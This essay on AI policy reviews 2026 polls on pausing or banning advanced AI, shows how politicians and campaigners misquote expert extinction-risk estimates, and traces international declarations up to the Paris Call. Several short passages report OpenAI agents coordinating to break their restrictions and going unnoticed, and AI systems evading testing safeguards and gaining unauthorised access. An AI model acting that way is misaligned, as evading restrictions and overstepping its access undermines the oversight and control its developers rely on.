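Several of these sponsors want tighter limits on AI, and respondents who can only accept or reject a pause cannot show that they would prefer something milder. The AI Policy Institute, an American research group that polls on AI regulation, tested this in June 2026 with an online survey of 1,007 likely voters. The ban proposed in its *AI Toplines* (2026) would make it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe. The Institute asked voters to compare this ban with two alternatives.

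| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Mandatory safety and security standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

At least 42% of voters therefore preferred a ban to no regulation but did not choose it over mandatory standards. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the 63% as a rejection of unregulated AI more than a call for prohibition.

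In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, which offered four options, 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 30% is consistent with the two-thirds who accepted a pause in the Future of Life Institute's survey, because many people will accept a halt if someone proposes it but choose a slowdown if they can. Perhaps a fifth to a third of Americans would pick a halt as their first choice.

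### Working with other countries

Two American polls from the spring and early summer of 2026 included direct questions about international cooperation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters, conducted mostly by telephone from 15 to 18 May. When asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI regulation or act independently, 51% chose coordination and 49% chose independence, a difference within the three-point margin of error.

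A month later, the AI Policy Institute asked whether the United States should work with other countries on shared safety standards for the most advanced AI, which it compared to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation. It gave respondents an argument for each side. The argument against was that foreign governments could gain influence over American companies and that China might carry on without restrictions. Even so, 55% were in favour and 26% were against.

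Leaving out unsure respondents makes the two polls easier to compare, because nearly all of Fox's respondents chose a side while 19% of the AI Policy Institute's were unsure.

| | Coordinate with other countries (Fox News) | Support shared standards (AI Policy Institute, without the unsure) |
|---|---|---|
| All voters | 51% | 68% |
| Democrats | about 60% | 66% |
| Independents | 50% | 79% |
| Republicans | about 40% | 60% |

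Democrats answered both questions similarly, but the results for Republicans and independents differed by 20 points or more between the two polls. The phrase "act independently" probably explains some of this gap, because it makes acting alone sound like a virtue. In the other poll, the alternative was to oppose shared standards. The pollsters also recruited people differently, Fox from a national voter file and the AI Policy Institute from opt-in online panels, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

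The AI Policy Institute's question was also not clearly about a global treaty. The argument in favour was about coordinating with allies, and in the argument against, China was outside the agreement. A voter could support an agreement among friendly democracies and still reject one with China. Fox did not specify which countries it meant. Neither question mentioned binding limits, inspections or penalties.

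The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that most American respondents in both parties favoured an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. This is evidence that Americans don't reject AI treaties on principle. But that ban would leave civilian AI alone, whereas a limit on superintelligence would restrict the most valuable products of some of the country's largest companies.

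The public also has some trust in international bodies. When the Future of Life Institute asked who should decide how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations were among the top three choices, along with national regulators and independent scientific organisations, while technology companies came fourth.

Both polls on cooperation predate the warnings of September 2026, so opinion may have changed since. Polls on the subject from outside the United States are harder to find, and no comparable poll of the Chinese public seems to exist.

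### If China pulls ahead

The usual objection to restraining AI development in the United States is that China would take the lead. Pollsters have included this possibility in several questions and gotten very different results.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful AI development, to manage risks to the United States, and rapid development, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose careful development. Fox News did not present falling behind China as a consequence of that choice, so a voter might reasonably have chosen careful development and still hoped that the United States would stay ahead.

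In April 2026, the American polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did, but gives no percentage. The majority favored stricter rules even though most voters in the firm's poll a year earlier had wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

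The answer was less clear in Politico's September 2026 poll, which found respondents split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce the risk (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). In the same poll, 63% said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, so some of them must reject, or be unsure about, a slowdown that could help a rival. President Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

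Part of the difference may be that "stricter rules" sounds like a normal requirement for any industry, while "slow down" sounds like giving up. Support for American leadership also depends on the wording. Gallup found that 79% of Americans consider it important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, but slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents called competition with China extremely or very important. Most people seem to want the country to lead, but far fewer feel strongly about it.

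All these questions test whether voters would accept restraint by the United States alone. A treaty is meant to restrain China as well, so voters who refuse to let the United States fall behind might still support one. Their support would then depend on whether they expect China to comply. In an older poll by America's New Majority Project, an initiative linked to the Republican politician Newt Gingrich, 74% of Americans and 66% of Democrats did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI.

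That distrust is as much a reason to want inspections as to reject an agreement. U.S.-Soviet arms-control treaties included ways to check compliance because neither side trusted the other. A useful poll would describe an agreement that limits both countries and includes inspections, and explain what it would cost and what happens if one side cheats. Pollsters do not seem to have run one yet.

### Do warnings change what people think?

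Campaigners who publicise high risk estimates hope that people will believe in the danger, then support a policy to reduce it, then care enough about that policy to base their vote on it. A message can succeed at one step and fail at the next, so each step needs its own test.

The best evidence on how warnings of catastrophe affect people's concerns about AI comes from *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They tested some critics' argument that talk of extinction distracts the public from harm AI already does, such as discrimination by biased systems. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to read news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms, or the benefits of AI, and then measured their concerns.

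Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned people headlines to read and found that headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harms. The random assignment indicates that the headlines caused the increase. In every group, people remained much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

This is good evidence that people can take on a new worry without dropping an old one, at least during a survey. It is weaker evidence about politics, because parliaments have limited time for debate and newspapers have limited front-page space. Extinction risk could take time and space away from discrimination even if no one became less concerned about discrimination.

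#### One evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people before and after a much longer exposure to the argument. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35, and then took questions. Kestin objected, for example, that models trained on human writing might be better at understanding human values. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

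| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The shift in the median makes the effect look larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, so a few people moving up could push the median into the next range. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 chose a higher range and 6 chose a lower one.

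People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. If that pattern is real, arguments for extinction risk affect people mainly when they first hear them, but ten experts are too few to establish much.

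The audience was self-selected, and no control group heard a different talk. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If the least convinced were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the results would overstate the effect. Soares is also one of the study's two authors. The paper acknowledges most of these limits.

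#### From belief to policy

Neither experiment shows that worried people become more supportive of a treaty. The "global priority" question at Harvard comes closest, but it repeats the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence, which doesn't mention a policy. Agreement was also so high beforehand that it could hardly rise. In a July 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the same sentence. In 2024, about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it.

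In Rethink Priorities' poll, people who expected extinction were more likely to support a pause, and people who clearly expected AI to do more good than harm were especially likely to oppose one. A general liking or dislike of AI could therefore explain both respondents' forecasts and their policy views. If so, persuading someone that extinction is more likely might not change their view of a pause.

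Even if the belief does cause the support, the effect could be small. Suppose 60% of people who think extinction likely favour a treaty, compared with 50% of everyone else, and that the belief causes the whole difference. If a remarkably successful campaign raised the share who think extinction likely from 27% to 37%, support for a treaty would rise by only one point, from 52.7% to 53.7%. The 27% comes from The Argument's poll of voters, and the other percentages are invented for illustration.

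Climate researchers have tested more directly how expert opinion affects public views. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) told some of their 10,527 participants how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. Participants' estimates of that agreement became much more accurate, and their own belief in climate change rose slightly. The message did not directly increase their support for public action.

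AI experts have no such consensus, so the result of a similar experiment is harder to predict. Learning that the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction at 5% might lower the estimate of someone who thinks extinction "likely", but shock someone who had never considered the possibility. The Center for AI Safety's statement gives no number, so it cannot reassure the first person in this way. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to see either an expert probability or a consensus statement about AI and then measured their support for a treaty.

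Messages about China may affect policy preferences more directly. America's New Majority Project asked the same people about AI policy before and after raising the threat of China becoming the world leader. Afterwards, 33% wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, which the Project describes as a 14% increase. Respondents could probably guess what the pollster was testing, and this poll also had no control group. Still, voters who hear about extinction from one side will usually hear about China from the other, so an experiment that presents only the extinction message would probably overstate its effect in a real debate.

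Priority is the least studied of the three. Few voters put AI among their top issues, and respondents can agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority without having to give up anything else. Researchers could test priority better by asking people to rank AI against housing or health care some weeks after reading a warning, or by asking whether they would stop supporting a candidate they otherwise liked because of the candidate's position on a treaty.

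## How do politicians and campaigners cite the estimates?

A politician who wants governments to act together on AI can cite a probability to show how large the danger is, a survey or open letter to show that experts are worried, or a poll to show that voters want action. The probability has to be roughly right. The politician only has to report the survey accurately, because it can show that experts are worried even if their worries are mistaken. A poll shows that voters want a treaty only if the pollster asked about one.

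### A sentence without a number

Politicians have often quoted the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement instead of a probability. Its signatories called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read it in full to the European Parliament that September in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She proposed a global panel of scientists, companies and independent experts, modelled on the IPCC, the UN body that summarises climate science for governments. She also wanted minimum global standards for safe and ethical AI.

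Rishi Sunak, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), quoted the same sentence six weeks later, shortly before he hosted an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. But he placed losing control of AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told people not to lose sleep over it, and said that "some experts think it will never happen at all". He argued for acting even if this was unlikely, because the consequences would be very serious and many AI developers were themselves warning of them. He too proposed an expert panel on the IPCC model and a first international statement on the risks, and he defended inviting China to the summit. He refused to rush into regulation, however, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

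Both leaders reported the statement accurately and asked for fairly modest things. People who think the danger is remote can still support a panel to study it.

Campaigners have since used the sentence to support stronger measures. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, its staff brief them individually about extinction risk and ask them to publicly support binding regulation. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians from several parties had signed ControlAI's statement. They make up less than a tenth of the two houses of Parliament. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, names Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as a leader of the campaign.

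The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* ends the experts' sentence at "global priority", omitting its mention of pandemics and nuclear war. It then claims that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". This is ControlAI's own view, but a hurried reader could easily attribute it to the Nobel laureates mentioned just before.

Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, quoted the shortened sentence in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, on 8 January 2026, and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. The transcript in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) shows that he ended the quotation where ControlAI does and described the signatories in almost the same words. He then gave his own opinion that extinction risk should be *the* global priority, which goes further than the signatories did. According to the same transcript, Lord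 Goldsmith, another Conservative, quoted the same 2023 statement in full but said that hundreds of experts had signed it "recently", when it was more than two and a half years old. The transcript also shows that Baroness Cass, who sits with no party, said she could drop some of her quotations because her colleagues had already heard them.

In the German version, ControlAI changes the meaning by writing that the experts "have warned that AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signatories had compared the priority the risks should get, not their size. The claim has some support, since forecasters in the XPT thought AI more likely than nuclear weapons to cause extinction, but the people ControlAI cites did not make it. The German text also mistakenly calls on Canada to negotiate, which suggests that ControlAI adapts one template for several countries.

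| Who cited the sentence | Version used | Measure it was meant to support |
|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen, 2023 | Quoted in full | Global expert panel, minimum global standards |
| Sunak, 2023 | Quoted in full, with doubts added | Global expert panel, international statement on the risks |
| ControlAI, British campaign | First half | Binding national regulation of the most powerful AI |
| ControlAI, German campaign | "On par with nuclear war" | Negotiated ban on superintelligence, with verification |

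The statement supports a ban no more directly than it supports a panel. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed it but did not sign the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, so a campaigner who cites "CEOs of leading AI companies" in support of a ban is citing people who have not endorsed one.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The survey claim with the longest history is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction. It comes from the 2022 round of ESPAI, reported in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The survey asked respondents for the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 10%.

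The claim spread quickly in early 2023. In May, Sundin collected several versions of it in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* and found that 162 people had answered the question. The table adds a later version from the House of Lords.

| Who | What they said | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Tristan Harris, technology critic | Half of AI researchers see a 10% or greater chance that humans "go extinct from their inability to control AI" | Disempowerment disappears |
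| Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute | One AI researcher in two puts the risk of AI "causing human extinction" at 10% or higher | Disempowerment and loss of control disappear |
| Yuval Noah Harari, historian | The answers came from "over 700 top academics" | The count for the whole survey replaces the count for this question |
| A British peer | "A majority" gave at least 10% to an outcome "as bad as human extinction" | Half becomes a majority |

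Harris and Tegmark treated respondents who feared that machines would permanently run the world, with everyone still alive, as if they feared that everyone would die. They also attributed the answers to "AI researchers" in general, although 83% of those invited had not replied. And they picked a question that drew higher answers than the one about AI advances in general, for which the median was 5%.

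In *A pause on superintelligent AI?*, the blogger lovkush quotes the peer, who was arguing for a moratorium and binding international regulation. Unlike Harris and Tegmark, the peer kept the reference to outcomes other than extinction. But a median of 10% among 162 people guarantees only that at least 81 of them answered 10% or more, and Sundin gives the number as 81, exactly half.

Sundin overcorrects by dividing the 162 answers by all 4,271 invitations and reporting a response rate of 4%, even though most respondents never saw this question. AI Impacts assigned the question at random, so the 162 answers are representative of everyone who took the survey, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 2023 answers were similar, with between 38% and 51% of respondents giving at least a 10% chance, depending on the question.

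A speaker could accurately say that roughly two-fifths to half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about as bad as extinction. That is harder to fit into a speech, but it conveys nearly the same level of worry among researchers, without establishing how large the danger is.

The peer used the survey for both purposes. The peer cited it along with unnamed reviews that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%, then said that even a 1% risk would be "unthinkable in aviation or the nuclear industry". Campaigners in 2023 likewise asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers saw a 10% chance of a crash. Sundin objects that there is no plane yet, or even a blueprint, and compares asking researchers about superintelligence to asking the Wright brothers how safe a jumbo jet would be.

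Sundin is right that a 10% estimate from an aircraft engineer is very different from one by an AI researcher. The engineer can use test results and records of past crashes, while the researcher is mostly guessing. But passengers would not board a plane whose engineers could only guess at its safety, so poor evidence does not make the comparison reassuring. Sundin's better point is that nobody was boarding the plane in 2023, though this has less force now that companies say they are trying to build superintelligence.

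Sundin also shows how easily someone could distort the same survey in the opposite direction. Respondents gave an average probability of 24% to an "extremely good" long-run outcome and 26% to one that was "on balance good". As a parody, he suggests that a headline writer could add the two figures and announce that researchers see a 50% chance of AI leading to "paradise".

### When a median sounds like a head count

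Readers can also mistake ESPAI's 5% median for a share of researchers. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, Grace warns against this reading, which she says "would be much less alarming" than the real result. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, more than ten times the share this misreading implies.

Scientific American avoided the problem by reporting that half of respondents put the probability at 5% or more, but Gizmodo's headline presented the 5% as what "researchers say", as if they had agreed on a figure. The article also reported that about half of the researchers who leaned optimistic gave a very bad outcome a "non-zero" chance. The survey had found that 48% of them gave it at least 5%, so this wording wrongly implies that the other half answered zero. A picture caption said that "some researchers" saw at least a 10%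 chance of extinction through loss of control, whereas the British peer had said "a majority" when citing almost the same finding.

### One researcher's 10%

In September 2026, one person's estimate spread more widely than any survey. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who backed him, gave the figure of more than 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had drawn over 110 million views.

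Within days, people had merged the two men's warnings. Ro Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, wrote that Anthropic's "lead AI safety researcher just resigned" and had put the chance of extinction at 10%. But Coxon was the one who resigned, while the estimate came from Hubinger, who kept his job. The mistake matters because giving up a job makes a person's warning seem more sincere. Khanna also left out the ten-year time frame of Hubinger's estimate.

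The petition site Care2 also merged the dates, in a petition that more than 29,000 people signed. The petition's title, *AI Insiders Put the Odds of Human Extinction at 10 Percent*, attributes one man's estimate to a group, and the text beneath warns that AI could kill all of humanity by 2030. A reader who combines the two gets a 10% chance of extinction by 2030, which neither researcher had claimed. If Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, it would come to only about 4% by the end of 2030.

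Khanna and Care2 asked only for domestic measures. Khanna wanted a federal agency, certification of AI models before release, liability and compulsory insurance, criminal penalties, and hearings with protection for whistleblowers. Care2 wanted Congress to pass a safety law. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) describes reactions from Congress that were also domestic. Democratic Senator Mark Kelly said Washington had to wake up, Republican Senator Ted Cruz pointed to legislation on catastrophic risks, and Republican Congresswoman Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI. The call for global rules that week came from the European Union, according to Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026).

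Axios noted that people in an AI lab may say 10% to express enormous uncertainty, while the public hears a safety warning. Hubinger's words support both readings. He called the figure his personal view, but he also wrote that he and his colleagues "really do earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone.

### Hinton's number in a Senate bill

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, has gone further than most American politicians in connecting an estimate to action abroad. His draft *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, March 2026) would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes laws to protect the public. It begins with findings about ten business leaders and scientists. Most of the findings are about jobs, wealth or surveillance. The only probability of extinction is Geoffrey Hinton's "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe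 out humanity, given without a date.

Most of the bill's requirements have little to do with Hinton's estimate. Before construction could resume, the government would have to review AI products for threats to "the future of humanity", among other things. But Congress would also have to prevent job losses, share the industry's wealth, keep electricity bills from rising and ensure union jobs at new data centres. Someone could support or oppose most of these requirements whether they put the risk of extinction at zero or 20%.

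The bill would put economic pressure on other countries through export controls, rather than rely on an agreement between governments. It would ban sales of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Read literally, the ban would apply even to a country with strict safety testing if it lacked similar rules on wealth and labour.

Sanders also quotes AI leaders who have said they favour slowing down, and he includes their conditions. Hassabis said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Amodei favoured trying to slow down if other countries did too. But the bill's moratorium would begin in the United States whether or not anyone else joined, so these two statements are better support for a treaty than for the bill.

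The next month, Sanders called for a treaty. The Guardian's *Bernie Sanders Urges International Cooperation to Halt AI's 'Runaway Train'* (2026) reports that he held a panel with leading Chinese scientists and compared an AI treaty with Cold War nuclear agreements. The Kashmir Reader describes him also citing Hinton's range in arguing for a treaty, and complaining that there was still no international AI treaty and no serious debate in Congress.

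By September, Sanders had changed his approach. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), he became the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. The announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders calls for international agreements to prevent it worldwide, but contains no probability. Sanders and his co-sponsor, Greg Casar, argued instead from past events. Over 1,000 of OpenAI's agents had accessed the internet and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar also reminded AI companies of their earlier promises to stop if their systems became unsafe.

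Opponents can't dismiss such incidents as guesses about the future, which is an advantage over p(doom). But a group of agents that evades its restrictions for two weeks is still far from one that could end humanity. Sanders and Casar's argument depends on a judgment about how likely such incidents are to lead to agents that dangerous, which they don't state.

### Signatures and polls as a mandate

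On 29 January 2026, the House of Lords debated a question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt about whether the government would propose an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. One speaker argued that "global momentum is already here", because 800 prominent figures and more than 100,000 other people had signed the 2025 call for a prohibition (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026).

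A hundred thousand signatures is about one for every 80,000 people on Earth. The total shows that the campaign can find many supporters, but not what everyone else thinks. A survey of 2,000 randomly chosen people would be much better evidence of public opinion.

Campaigners commission polls, and a politician can accurately cite the British and American majorities that accept a ban when a pollster proposes one. But a minister who opposed a ban could just as honestly claim a mandate from the AI Policy Institute's poll, in which most American voters preferred mandatory safety standards.

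The 2025 statement gives public opinion a different role. Its signatories want the prohibition to stay in place until there is "strong public buy-in" for superintelligence. Companies would therefore need public support to proceed, and the ban would continue if the public were merely undecided. Sanders includes the buy-in condition in the findings of his data-centre bill.

### Why some politicians reject the warnings

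President Trump is the most powerful opponent of acting on the warnings. On 10 September 2026, two days after the warnings began to dominate the news, he said he had no concerns about AI causing human extinction. His priority was to keep the United States ahead of China, according to Business Standard's *Trump brushes aside warnings that AI could lead to human extinction* (2026). Four days later he called the fears a "hoax" and part of a "sick conspiracy". According to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026), Trump asked why chief executives would seek rules that could cripple their own companies, argued that any slowdown would waste America's lead, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also attacked Amodei for wanting to slow down, according to Geo News' *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

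His adviser David Sacks says there is a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that September's alarm was a coordinated campaign linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) reports that on 21 September Trump also said the people behind the AI warnings had earlier predicted that everyone would be dead. Past false alarms are a fair reason to discount a new warning if it comes from the same person using the same reasoning. But Hinton and Hubinger are not responsible for other people's failed predictions. Every past prediction of human extinction has also necessarily been wrong, since nobody could have survived a correct one.

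Trump's and Sacks's arguments about motives also don't explain why academics with no AI company to protect give similar estimates. Trump finds it suspicious that executives would ask for rules that hurt their own businesses, but people usually take a request against one's own interests as a sign of sincerity. Sacks at least offers a motive, which is that regulation might hold back the companies' open-source rivals.

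The China argument doesn't depend on the probability. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% and still oppose a slowdown because they expect China to go ahead and the risk to remain. An agreement that also bound China would largely meet that objection, unless China cheated.

Surprisingly, these politicians don't cite the low estimates that would help them. In the 2022 survey behind the "half of AI researchers" claim, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0% chance. The XPT's superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%. Perhaps Trump and Sacks see no point in arguing over a number when they have already called the whole subject a hoax. Citing even a 0.38% risk would also be awkward for Trump, who says he has no concerns.

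British opponents of a moratorium have mostly avoided questions of motive. In an answer to Lord Hunt, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), the government said that people still disagree about what superintelligence is and whether anyone can achieve it. The government relies on its AI Security Institute to identify risks as they emerge. Three days after that answer, a minister argued in the moratorium debate that Britain would best protect itself by becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI, according to Hersey's *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push* (2026).

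The lack of a definition is a practical problem for a treaty, because inspectors need to know what they are looking for, but it is not evidence that the risk is low. The minister's argument is weaker on loss of control, the danger that most worried the peers. British expertise might help the country test AI systems and defend itself against them, but it would not stop a company in California or Shenzhen from losing control of one.

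Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, came closest to using the disagreement among experts as a reason for caution about a ban. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), he contrasts Hinton, who thinks superintelligence is close, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is a long way off, and places Amodei and Hassabis between them. They disagree about timing, which doesn't show that superintelligence would be safe. His main objection was that a moratorium would be unenforceable, a view he had reached after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. If he is right, a higher estimate of the risk would not make it work any better. The peer who cited the 2022 survey had also conceded that a ban would be hard to agree and even harder to enforce, but called it "our only hope".

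## Do international agreements and official reports rely on the estimates?

Politicians often cite estimates of extinction risk when they call for an international agreement, but the texts governments have signed so far don't include them. The main declarations since 2023 treat an AI catastrophe as possible but give no probability and cite no surveys. The scientists who write official reports for governments have not agreed on a single probability.

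### From Bletchley to New Delhi

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) is the first of these texts. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on it at the summit Rishi Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park. It describes a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable AI models. It does not define "catastrophic", which researchers have used for anything from $100 billion in damage to more than 800 million deaths. It also does not mention extinction, although Sunak and von der Leyen had both quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence about it in the two months before the summit.

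Like the Center for AI Safety's sentence, this wording is compatible with almost any estimate of the risk. The practical promises were also easy for governments to accept. The countries resolved to keep meeting, support a research network and develop their own policies, which could differ between countries. They would act "as appropriate" on the dangers of the most advanced models.

Six months later, at a summit in Seoul, companies and governments tried to be more specific. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks explaining the thresholds above which they would consider risks intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were voluntary, and each company set its own thresholds.

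The Seoul commitments allowed companies to base a threshold on an estimate of risk, so a company could have promised to stop if the chance of a catastrophe passed 1%. The leading companies mostly chose capabilities instead, such as whether a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. Testers can at least try to check for such a capability, but nobody can check whether the chance of extinction has passed 1%.

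Governments took the same approach. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a British government announcement, reports that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities could pose "severe risks" without proper safeguards.

The next two summits focused less on catastrophe. The closing statement in Paris in February 2025 was about inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain declined to sign it. Britain objected that the statement did not adequately address national security, so a refusal to sign does not necessarily mean a government thinks the danger is small. The New Delhi declaration a year later focused on access to AI and its economic and social benefits.

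### The Paris Call

Catastrophic risk returned to the agenda in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked real computer systems. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed a statement, reproduced in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They cited AI systems that had recently evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They also cited warnings from "leading scientists and executives" about the pace of development, but gave no numerical estimate of the risk.

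The signatories wanted mandatory testing before companies release their models, and common standards across countries. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed". As in Seoul, AI's capabilities would trigger action.

Seven weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with particular attention to dangerous misuse and to growing autonomy or misalignment, "including loss of control". They do not say how likely a loss of control is or how bad it would be.

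The developers make the firmest commitments. They promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The text gives no level of risk, so each developer can largely decide what is proportionate. The signatories also agree to share information about serious incidents, but only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak, and that it sets no shared risk limits. More than two years earlier, 27 nations had agreed in Seoul to work on such limits.

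The list of signatories has grown. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list, published the next day, added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that by 23 November Macron had counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

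Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI were among the first companies to sign. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion. The United States and China lead AI development, and both had accepted the Bletchley text, which asked much less of them.

The published versions also differ by one important word. In the Canadian text, the signatories see an urgent need for results in "transparency, incident reporting and risk management". The Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification", which means checking that others keep their promises. The Canadian page may carry an earlier draft, in which case someone chose to add the word later.

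| Text | How it describes severe harm | What the signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Keep cooperating, support research, develop national policies |
| Seoul company commitments, 2024 | Severe risks that would be intolerable | Publish thresholds, and stop if a model's risks cannot be kept below them |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | "Severe risks" | Develop shared thresholds |
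| Call for Control, September 2026 | "Serious risks to safety and security" | Nothing specific; they call on companies, governments and UN members to act |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Dangerous misuse and "loss of control" | Build a common evaluation framework, report incidents, be able to shut models down |

The 2026 texts don't describe obviously worse harm than the Bletchley Declaration, but the evidence behind them has changed more. By 2026 governments could cite things AI had already done, whereas their worries in 2023 were mainly about what it might do.

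### How scientists report their disagreement

The Bletchley summit also led to a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI. The British government told Parliament that Yoshua Bengio would lead this "State of the Science" report, which became the International AI Safety Report. Full editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026, and about a hundred experts contributed to each. Governments nominated members of an advisory panel, but the writers had the final say over the content.

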